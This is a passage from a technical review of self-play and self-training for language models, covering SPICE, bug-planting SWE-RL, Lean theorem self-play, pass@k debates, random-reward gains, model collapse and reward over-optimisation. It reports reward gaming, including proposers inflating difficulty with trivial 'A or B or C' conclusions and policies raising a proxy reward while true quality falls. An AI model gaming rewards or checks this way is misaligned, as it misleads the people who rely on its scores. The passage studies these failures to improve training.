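If the proposer and solver start as the same model, they start with the same knowledge, so the proposer's questions may contain little that is new to the solver. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave the proposer passages from 20,000 documents. The proposer wrote questions whose answers were in the passages, and the solver had to answer them without seeing the passages.

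One passage gave the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the Earth's distance from the Sun. Early in training, the proposer wrote a question about the Moon's diameter. Later it wrote one about the distance to a star the size of the Sun that an alien moon exactly covers. The solver had to work out that the moon and star must look equally wide, but the answer was still a number from the passage.

SPICE's proposer reward depends on V = s(1 − s), the variance of the solver's marks:

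r = exp(−(V − 0.25)²/0.02)

This gives 1 for a success rate of 50%, 0.82 for 25%, and 0.04 for 0% or 100%. Liu and colleagues tried the other two rewards in their own system. The average score was 44.9 with their reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 40.7 with Absolute Zero's. The scores reported for the separate groups of tests give averages of 44.1 and 41.9 for the last two instead, but the order stays the same. This comparison is the best evidence for aiming at a success rate near 50%, though it comes from one 4-billion-parameter model.

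The same model had started at 35.8, and the complete R-Zero and Absolute Zero methods raised it to 39.5 and 40.7, respectively. In a separate comparison, SPICE scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without. The size of SPICE's lead needs confirmation, because many of its scores match the best competing score to the decimal. For one of the four models, they match on seven of eleven tests, which would rarely happen with independent training runs.

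In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) gave the model only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra". The model writes a question, a line of reasoning and an answer. It must then reach the same answer twice more, once from the question alone and once from a paraphrase. A second filter drops questions on which the current model's answer always matches the proposed one.

The model in training, the student, sees only the question. A teacher, whose parameters are a running average of the student's, also sees the reasoning and the self-written answer. The student writes its own solution, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. Mistakes in the self-written answer do less damage because the student doesn't imitate that answer directly. When the researchers turned off the filters and made 75% of the answers wrong, accuracy on the knowledge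 test MMLU fell by 1.9 points, compared with 5.7 when the model imitated the answers directly.

Google's small Gemma 4 E2B improved from 37.5% to 47.7% on MMLU when it had to answer without reasoning first. When allowed to reason, it scored 69.9% before this training and 71.1% after, so most of the 10.2-point gain without reasoning came from making better use of what the model already knew. On school mathematics with reasoning, its score rose by 8.2 points. The larger E4B model, also with reasoning, averaged 76.0% on four tests after training, slightly more than the 75.3% it reached with curated questions and solutions.

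Sick and colleagues say that their method "can only amplify existing knowledge", and that an error the model makes consistently will pass the filters. Documents can provide knowledge that the model lacks, but perhaps only to a limited extent. SPICE's solver receives only a mark, so it can learn a new fact from a question only if one of its attempts happens to be right. *Dr. Zero* (2026) lets the solver use a search engine as well, so it can look up facts that its parameters don't contain.

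### Planting and repairing bugs

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, object that "zero" self-play can't teach a model anything beyond its own knowledge and the rules of the environment. Someone with only a Python interpreter, they argue, could learn all the details of Python but not what is in the world's software. They therefore placed their model in real code repositories, where it both plants bugs and repairs them:

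1. The model works out how to run the project's tests, then breaks some of the code and removes or weakens tests that would reveal the bug.
2. A program checks that working tests now fail and that every changed file contributes to the failure.
3. In the solver role, the model gets the broken code and the missing tests, and has to write a repair that passes.
4. Failed repairs become new, more complicated bugs.

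The reward for planting a bug is 1 − 1.8s, where s is the solver's success rate at repairing it, if s is between 0 and 1. The reward is therefore 0.55 at a 25% success rate and only 0.1 at 50%. It is −0.8 if the solver always or never repairs the bug, and −1 if the bug is invalid. The model's scores rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Throughout training, it outscored a model trained in the same repositories on human-written bug reports and tests. The self-play training included no bug descriptions in ordinary language, which both benchmarks use.

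When Wei and colleagues simply told the model to plant bugs, it ended up making trivial one-line changes. They got better results by telling it to delete larger pieces of code or undo past changes. In both cases the solver has to restore behaviour that the project's programmers had already built, so the solutions come from human work even though no person wrote the exercises.

*SWE-growth* (2026) uses a model's weaknesses more directly. In each round, it builds new bugs from tasks that the solver failed in the previous round. This comes close to practising on a pattern of failures, but the training program collects the failures, and the process starts from bugs that human developers had fixed. A frozen teacher model also attempts each task.

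### Why the loops level off

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied long training runs on theorems in Lean, which keeps false proofs out of the training data. Progress still levelled off, because the proposer, which writes the problems, made them harder simply by giving them long conclusions of the form "A or B or C". These lowered the solver's success rate without teaching it anything useful. Late in training, more than 80% of the proposer's problems had such conclusions.

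To fix this, they require the proposer to write a simpler problem related to a particular theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved. A third copy of the model, the guide, then scores the problem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by a difficulty score, so a problem that the guide scores zero gets no reward, however hard it is.

The researchers estimated that this method would eventually prove 7% more of about 3,300 theorems than ordinary reinforcement learning. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of them than a 671-billion-parameter model could in four attempts at each. The small model had practised on these same theorems, making about 1,600 attempts at each, so the result doesn't make it the better prover in general. But Lean checked the proofs, so the extra theorems are real progress on this set.

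The solver can also stall the loop. If it gives nearly the same answer each time it attempts a problem, its success rate on most problems is either 0 or 1, and the proposer gets no useful reward. Freezing the proposer doesn't help, because the solver soon learns all it can from the kinds of problems the proposer writes.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that stable training depends more on which problems enter the training set than on the reward. In their experiments, a strict filter on problems kept training stable with every reward they tried, including agreement among the solver's own answers, and no reward kept it stable without the filter. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, a proposer with access to correct answers made training collapse faster, because clean problems let the solver settle sooner on answers that agreed but were wrong.

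A filter that keeps out invalid problems can prevent collapse, but valid problems can still be useless for learning, as the Lean experiments show. More reliable checking does seem to help. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) used formal verification of Rust programs and reports smooth gains from more questions and more rounds. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) instead stabilizes R-Zero's proposer with a few human-written examples, so it still relies on some human data.

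### What "zero data" leaves out

R-Zero and Absolute Zero train on no human-written question–answer pairs, and one of R-Zero's developers told VentureBeat that the approach entirely avoids having to find, label and curate data. But people still made many of the choices that determine what the models practise.

| System | Starting model | Source of problems | Source of answers | Other human choices |
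|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 | One tiny seed program | Python | Three task types, banned packages |
| R-Zero | Qwen3 or OctoThinker | A prompt for competition mathematics | Majority vote | Agreement range, penalty for similar questions |
| SPICE | Qwen3 or OctoThinker | 20,000 documents | The documents | Question formats |
| On-Policy Self-Training | Gemma 4, already instruction-tuned | Topic names | The model | Two filters |
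| Self-play SWE-RL | Meta's Code World Model, before reinforcement learning | Code repositories | Tests | Ways to plant bugs, minimum bug size |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Lean prover | About 3,300 theorems | Lean | The guide's scoring rules |

Absolute Zero's seed program just returns its input, and Zhao and colleagues say the loop can start without that program. The choice of Python matters much more because it makes every answer checkable. R-Zero's prompt lists fields of mathematics and specifies problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. Bailey and colleagues wrote their guide's instructions after a long trial run in which they read the generated problems to look for flaws.

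New domains can require more preparation. In *GeoX*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted Absolute Zero's three task types to satellite images. They had to supply the images, a sample problem, a library of geometric functions and a tool that outlines objects.

The choice of source material also largely determines what improves. With only mathematical documents, SPICE's model averaged 53.4 on mathematics and 29.8 on general reasoning, compared with 44.4 and 37.0 with only general documents. Sick and colleagues' model wrote its own exercises, but the researchers chose topics that covered the subjects of their main tests.

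## New ability or better use of an old one

The common argument that a model can't learn anything new from its own output is sound for facts but fails for skills. It extends to all self-training a claim by Sick and colleagues that training on self-written exercises can only amplify what a model already knows. Applied to skills, it would mean that the gains described so far came from abilities the models already had after pretraining. Experiments meant to tell new skills from old ones have been hard to interpret.

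### The argument that a model can't teach itself

The argument has three premises, the last of which usually goes unstated:

1. Self-training computes its signal from the model's own outputs.
2. Processing those outputs adds no information about the world.
3. Without new information about the world, a model can't gain a new ability.

The claim about processing is a theorem, the data-processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, M the model before self-training and M′ the model afterwards. If W can affect M′ only through M, then

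I(W; M′) ≤ I(W; M)

Here, I is the mutual information, the average number of bits of information that one variable provides about another. Suppose a phone number appears nowhere in the pretraining text. If we sample a million guesses from the model and train it on the most common one, it will contain no more information about the number than before. Randomness in the sampling doesn't help, because it is independent of the number.

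In RLVR, part of the training signal comes from outside the model, because a program compares each answer with something the model didn't produce. Only a closed loop could get its signal solely from the model's own outputs, and even there the questions usually come from outside. The comparison in RLVR provides little information, though. A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit, and only 0.29 bits on average if the model is right 5% of the time. The correctness marks on DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million training answers therefore came to less than 0.7 megabytes, compared with trillions of tokens in pretraining.

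Much of the feedback from verifiers is reliable calculation rather than information about the world. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, and a proof checker only applies fixed rules. Such calculation can still be very useful. Zhou and colleagues trained a model only on the programs it wrote that launched without errors. Its gains built up over three rounds, and it improved on all 25 test tasks, which were of kinds it hadn't practised. Checks that involve a laboratory experiment or a live computer system can also supply facts that nobody could have deduced.

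A model can gain a new ability without new information, because mutual information does not measure how much computation it takes to use information. Someone who knows the product of two large primes has, in this sense, complete information about the primes, but may have no practical way to find them. The rules of chess also determine the best move in every position, yet AlphaZero needed millions of games to learn to play well.

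The argument therefore holds only in part. A closed loop can't teach a model what happened yesterday or whether a particular reader likes poems about the sun, but it may still teach the model to do reliably what it could previously do only by luck or after a long search.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) turn this reply into a formal theory in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They suggest that a model's hidden knowledge could include its most probable complete answer. A program can quickly compute the probability a model gives to any particular answer, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model.

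Greedy decoding often misses the most probable answer because it picks the most probable token at each step. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A, ten continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, the model continues the same way 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding starts with A and therefore returns one of the 6% answers instead of the 36% answer.

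In the theory, the reward for an answer is its log probability under the original model, a kind of reward that Fu and colleagues later studied over repeated rounds. A model counts as sharpened if, on all but a share ε of prompts, it gives the original model's most probable answer with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Modest sharpening is enough in practice, because greedy decoding always finds an answer whose probability is above one half. In the example, training would only have to raise the probability from 0.36 to just over 0.5.

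The simplest method draws N answers to each prompt, keeps the most probable one and fine-tunes the model on it. This works only if the favourite answer turns up among the N. Huang and colleagues measure how likely that is with the coverage coefficient

C = E[1 / π(y*|x)]

where y* is the favourite answer to prompt x, π is the original model and E is the average over prompts. If every favourite has a probability of 0.36, C is 2.8. If one favourite in ten has a probability of only 0.001, C rises to about 100. To be 95% sure of drawing such an answer at least once, one needs about 3,000 attempts.

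The main results show that the number of samples this method needs grows in proportion to C, and that in the worst case no method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities can avoid this growth. If the model starts with poor coverage, sharpening needs too many samples to be practical.

Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can be an exception. If the answers' probabilities depend in a simple way on a limited number of features, what the algorithm learns from one answer carries over to others it has never drawn. The number of answers it must draw then depends on the number of features instead of on C, and can be exponentially smaller. Huang and colleagues call their example "quite stylized", so it is better evidence that exploration can help in principle than that it will help a real language model.

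Huang and colleagues used seven models and six tasks to test whether the most probable answer is right, an empirical question that none of these theorems addresses. In every combination, correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, and picking the most probable of 50 answers beat taking an ordinary sample. This method didn't always beat greedy decoding. With GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, for instance, it favoured short answers with too little reasoning.

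Fine-tuning on the selected answers raised a small Phi model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 19% relative to greedy decoding, but raised its accuracy on school mathematics by only 2%. Both figures are probably high, because the team trained only on combinations that had already looked promising and reported the best saved version from each run.

### Counting what a model can solve in many attempts

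If training only sharpens a model, the model should become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but should not solve new ones. Researchers test this by comparing pass@k before and after training.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second, so pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%. But with 64 attempts per problem, the base model has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96%, chance of solving each one. The trained model still solves only the first, so its pass@64 is 50%. The base model has the higher pass rate from 14 attempts onward.

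Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

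| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, the model gained 16 points on the problems it practised but only 3 on new ones, and the share of new problems it could solve in 256 attempts kept falling. Each step used 128 problems, so by step 450 the model had gone through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. Overfitting may therefore explain much of the decline.

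Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's abilities set the limit for RLVR, but the results of their comparison of six training algorithms are less negative. Given 256 attempts per problem, three of the six trained models slightly beat the base model on the 821 new problems, and all six did on MATH-500. Shorter training therefore left the range of solvable problems roughly unchanged.

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models solved. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those. They also report that the base model assigns high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that the base model could have written them itself. But this analysis used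 only two AIME problems, too few to show that all of the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model.

By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (fine-tuned on its solutions) beat its base model at every number of attempts. This fits the information argument, since a stronger model's solutions add information from outside the base model.

### Evidence that training can add solvable problems

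Yue and colleagues may have stopped training too early. Their run lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Liu, Diao and colleagues' *ProRL* (2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves, including some that the starting model failed in every attempt. The method uses varied tasks and a KL penalty, and periodically resets the reference model so that the penalty doesn't hold training back.

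Another reply is that GRPO ignores problems the model never solves in training, although these are the ones that would extend its range. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to fix this over three rounds of training. In each round, the model first attempts every training problem 256 times. The researchers then pick 20 to 43 problems that it rarely or never solves, and a teacher model writes solutions to them. The model trains on those solutions before practising with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

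Across five models and three mathematics tests, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas with ordinary RLVR it fell by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem. After training, the models could solve the problem in 226 of these cases, but in 38 others they could no longer solve a problem they had solved before.

This is evidence that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but not that a model can do this alone, because the teacher's solutions come from outside. It is also unclear how much the reinforcement learning added, since Cai and colleagues didn't compare their method with training on those solutions alone. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models had been distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1, which is strong at competition mathematics, yet this model solved none of the 2024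 AIME problems on its first attempt and only 17% within 256 attempts. Its answers may have been cut off or been in the wrong format for the grader. If so, some of the "new" problems became solvable only because the models learned to finish their answers or format them correctly.

### What pass@k can't show

Failing many times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. 256 failures in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that its success rate is below about 1.2%. The trained model in the two-problem example might still solve the second problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a test with 64 attempts would probably miss it.

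A lucky guess also counts as a solution. Someone guessing at random among the 1,000 possible AIME answers has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. To address this, Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that a model could guess without reasoning, then read the solutions to the hardest ones left. The base model had solved seven of these, and in five of the six clear cases at least one solution was sound. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

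With enough attempts, even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution to any problem. Saying that a solution was already in the base model's distribution is therefore uninformative unless we also say how often the model produces it. If training raises a model's success rate from one in a billion to 90%, most people would call that a new ability, even though the base model could already produce the solution.

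Greater reliability can also make longer tasks possible. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time will complete the task about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it will succeed about 90% of the time. The model has learned no new step, but it can now usually complete a task it almost always failed before, which matters more to users than whether the ability counts as new.

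### Borrowing a few of the trained model's choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, asked which changes in a model's behaviour produce the gain from reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then tried to reproduce this gain by intervening in the base model's output as it generated text.

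In the main experiment, both models predicted the next token from the text so far at every step. If their most probable tokens matched, the base model sampled the next token as usual. If they differed, which happened at about 4% of positions, a program inserted the trained model's choice.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | – |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
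| Same start, with the base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| The trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The trained model began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same produced a third of the gain. Presumably the word triggers a careful style of solution that the base model could already produce. This part of the gain looks very much like better use of an old ability.

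The 4% figure understates the trained model's influence. Answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model supplied roughly 250 per answer, and each one affected everything that followed. In the successful answers that the researchers examined, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only a few were words like "Wait". Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at set places cut its accuracy to 4.5%, so the benefit depends on choosing the right word in the right place.

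The researchers also tested sharpening directly with a method called power sampling, which draws complete answers with probabilities proportional to

π(y|x)⁴

Power sampling aims to draw answers with probability proportional to the fourth power of their probability under the base model. This distribution is the exact solution to the RLHF objective when the reward is the answer's log probability under the base model and β is 1/3. On MATH-500, power sampling gave three base models between 18% and 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On the harder AIME problems, it gave no consistent gain. These results count against the view that RLVR merely strengthens whatever the base model already prefers, but they don't refute it, because the sampler only approximates the target distribution and had trouble with long answers. On AIME, 22% of its responses had no final answer, compared with 12%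 for ordinary sampling.

The mixed system's performance is also relevant to the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance, but its lead over the trained model probably isn't. Training had taught the model useful choices, and the loss of variety that came with training was at least partly avoidable. The experiment doesn't show whether the base model could have found the same solutions alone, because the mixed system always had the trained model's help.

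### Gains from random rewards

Some improvements can't come from new information, because the reward contained none. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and rewarded it at random. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Rewarding answers that matched a wrong label raised accuracy by about 24 points. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards, notes that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

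Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before the update stops raising it. A token at 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards raise and lower token probabilities equally on average, but clipping blocks more of the increases for rare tokens, which biases the model towards what it already does.

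For this model, that habit was writing Python code in its reasoning, even though nothing ran the code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a newsletter post on the study, reports that the share of answers with code rose from about 65% to more than 90%, and accuracy rose with it.

Another explanation is that the models had memorised test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem in 54.6% of cases, compared with only 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly made problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers that retrieve memorised answers. But its analysis treats every question that went from wrong to right during training as memorised,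 which assumes much of what it needs to prove.

Neither explanation covers all the results. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the bias from clipping is too small to account for the gains, and stronger models outside the Qwen family can also benefit. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that a Llama model improved with uninformative rewards on two kinds of reasoning task, although it almost never wrote code. The training questions matter too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math's mathematics when it was trained on mathematics questions, but did little when it was trained on ordinary chat requests.

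A simpler objection is that the starting scores were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least outscore the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt. Shao and colleagues' own follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, supports this objection with an irrelevant prompt that raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% without any training, nearly as much as random rewards did.

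These results mean that a higher score on an old test, especially from a Qwen model, is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the training signal, though correct rewards can still be useful. Studies of self-training need to include a comparison with random rewards and a test newer than the model.

### Gains from unfiltered answers

The simple self-distillation method from Zhang and colleagues at Apple also uses no signal of correctness, but its gains are harder to dismiss. All six models the team tested, from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families, improved. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that follows instructions directly gained 12.9 points, but the version trained to reason at length gained only 2.1.

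The team bases its explanation on two kinds of position in a program. At a "fork", such as the start of a function, several continuations could lead to a good solution. At a "lock", such as the name of a variable that the program has already defined, only one token is right, but many wrong ones still have a little probability. A high temperature helps the model explore at forks but causes mistakes at locks, while a low temperature reduces those mistakes but limits exploration.

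Small errors at locks add up. If a program has 300 locks and the model gets each right 99% of the time, it gets them all right only about 5% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy at each lock, that rises to about 74%. Training on samples without the improbable tokens teaches the model to avoid these mistakes, while the raised temperature keeps several options open at forks. The fine-tuned model can try more varied solutions without breaking its programs.

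To test whether correct programs contributed to the gain, the team sampled at a temperature of 2.0 without excluding improbable tokens. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and many drifted into nonsense in several languages. Training on these outputs still raised accuracy from 42.4% to 48.1%. The model can't have learned programming from them, so the gain must have come from changes in how it distributes probability among tokens.

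Unlike the longer RLVR runs, this training didn't narrow what the model could solve in a few attempts. On hard problems, the instruction-following Qwen model's pass@5 rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, more than its single-attempt accuracy did. The team didn't report results for hundreds of attempts, so the original model might have solved the same problems given enough attempts.

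## What goes wrong over many rounds of training

The Apple team trained each model on its own unfiltered programs only once. Repeating this kind of training can cause damage that doesn't show after one round. A model can forget rare words and facts, learn to raise its reward without doing the task, or lose the safe behaviour that earlier training gave it. These problems have different causes, and a test for one can easily miss the others.

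### Forgetting what is rare

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, in which successive models lose variety and accuracy as they train on their predecessors' output. Rare content disappears first, and later the output bears little resemblance to the original data. Policy collapse under majority voting is a different problem that arises within a single training run.

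Model collapse can happen even without a language model. Draw n numbers from a bell curve with variance σ², fit a new bell curve to them, draw n numbers from that one, and so on. If each fit computes the variance by dividing by n, the expected variance after t generations is

σ²(1 − 1/n)^t

The factor is below 1 because numbers in a sample lie slightly closer, on average, to their own mean than to the true mean. With 100 numbers per generation, the expected variance falls to 37% of the original after 100 generations and to 0.7% after 500.

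Dividing by n − 1 removes this bias, and Shumailov and colleagues' theorem assumes that each fit does so. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in any single run still shrinks to zero with probability 1. A few runs with very large variance keep the average up, so averaging over runs would hide the collapse. With 100 numbers per generation, the median run keeps only about 0.6% of its variance after 500 generations.

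*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that this collapse takes on the order of n generations, where n is the sample size, so it is slow when samples are large. It also shows that a word appearing λ times in the original text survives k generations with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). For ten generations, this lower bound is about 99% for a word that appears 50 times and 10% for a word that appears once.

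Real networks add errors of their own. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) fine-tuned a small pretrained model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. Each later generation started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the previous generation's output, mixed with varying amounts of human text. The table shows perplexity on human text (the exponential of the average next-token loss, where lower is better), which started at 47.

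| Human text in each generation's training data | Perplexity after ten generations | Rare words kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

Whether such results count as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in the research literature. They point out that the error of Shumailov and colleagues' language models rose at first and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They also object that many experiments delete all earlier data after each generation, which developers have no reason to do.

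Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers keep earlier training data. They trained successive generations of small language models from scratch on children's stories. The error rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories joined a growing pool that included the originals. Larger sets of purely synthetic stories only slowed the rise in error, so the size of the pool doesn't explain the result.

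They also proved a bound for a simple linear model. If new data replace old data, the squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If data accumulate, round i supplies 1/i of the pool, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks as 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so after 100 rounds the squared error is at most about 1.6 times that of the first round, compared with 100 times if new data replace old data.

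*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that mixing in real data doesn't remove the damage from synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who ask only whether the error keeps growing. The error can stay bounded and still be larger than it would be with real data alone.

Synthetic text can also help, at least for one round. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models and found that, on large datasets, replacing a third of the web text with rephrased web pages let models reach the same loss five to ten times faster. Training only on model-written textbooks gave notably worse results.

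### How much fresh data, and which filter

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, borrows a result from population genetics to estimate how much real data each generation needs. Diversity here is the chance that two random draws from the model differ. If each generation gets m real examples and many more synthetic ones, diversity settles at about

2m / (2m + 1)

of its value in the real data. One real example per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95%, however large the synthetic set is.

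Common items dominate that measure of diversity, so it can miss the loss of rare ones. An item that occurs once in 10,000 real examples has only a 63% chance of appearing among 10,000 fresh ones. Le's simplest models, which predict each word from the two before it, still lost half of their rare words when about 3,000 of the 30,000 words and punctuation marks in each generation were fresh. The amount of fresh data needed therefore depends on the rarest item the developers want to keep.

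Old data can't keep a model up to date when facts change. Le invented 2,000 people, assigned each a city, and moved 40% of them between model generations. Models that continued from their predecessors' weights, with 30% fresh data, named an outdated city for 21% of the people, compared with at most 3% for models trained only on fresh text. When nobody moved, the models that continued from earlier weights knew more than those trained only on fresh text.

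Filtering can make the loss of rare words worse. In Le's experiment with OPT-125m, keeping the half of the samples to which the model assigned the highest probability left 5% of the rare words after ten generations, while keeping a random half left 57%. Methods that select or reward confident answers could do similar damage when repeated, although Le did not test them on reasoning tasks.

A model can improve by training on its own outputs if a verifier with outside knowledge selects them. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on the best of its own images, as chosen by a verifier. It came close to the quality of a model trained on 60,000 real images. But the verifier had been trained on those 60,000 images, so the knowledge still came from real data. Yi and colleagues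 also prove that, in a linear model, this kind of training converges to the estimate built into the verifier, including its errors. A slightly biased verifier can therefore produce early gains that later stall or reverse.

A program could detect forgetting without human review by counting the distinct words and phrases in each generation's output and measuring each generation's loss on human text kept out of training. The probabilities a model assigns to its own text would be a poor measure of forgetting. Shumailov and colleagues found that later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, even as their errors accumulated.

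The human check that takes the least work is to set aside a test once, before the first round, with plenty of rare items. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, used 1,000 expert-labelled examples as such a test. For comparison, they also retrained a second series of models on the original human answers. The models trained on synthetic answers declined more, so repeated fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the damage. If the test covers facts that change, someone also has to update it.

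### Over-optimising a reward

A frozen reward model causes a different problem, because a policy optimised too far against it starts to give worse answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far optimisation can go before this happens. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

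Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold reward followed

R = d(α − βd)

For reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers, and falls back to its starting value at d = 4. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so it doesn't show the decline in gold reward.

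RLHF's KL penalty is supposed to prevent this, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it only had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, though they warn that this result may depend on the settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model, and correcting for answer length didn't eliminate it.

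More human comparisons do help, but slowly. With fewer than about 2,000, Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove, for a simplified setting, that the true gain can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. To double a limit set by the data, developers would need to raise the number of useful comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from 1,000 to about a trillion. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely fitted the predicted growth, which follows the square root of a logarithm.

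The proof assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on how good the answers are. New comparisons between answers from an already optimised policy don't meet this assumption. People making these comparisons can see the tricks the policy has found, which is presumably why a new round of RLHF gains more from new comparisons than from a larger number of old ones. If an AI judge makes the comparisons instead, training optimises the policy for the judge's own biases, such as favouring longer answers.

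### Passing tests without doing the task

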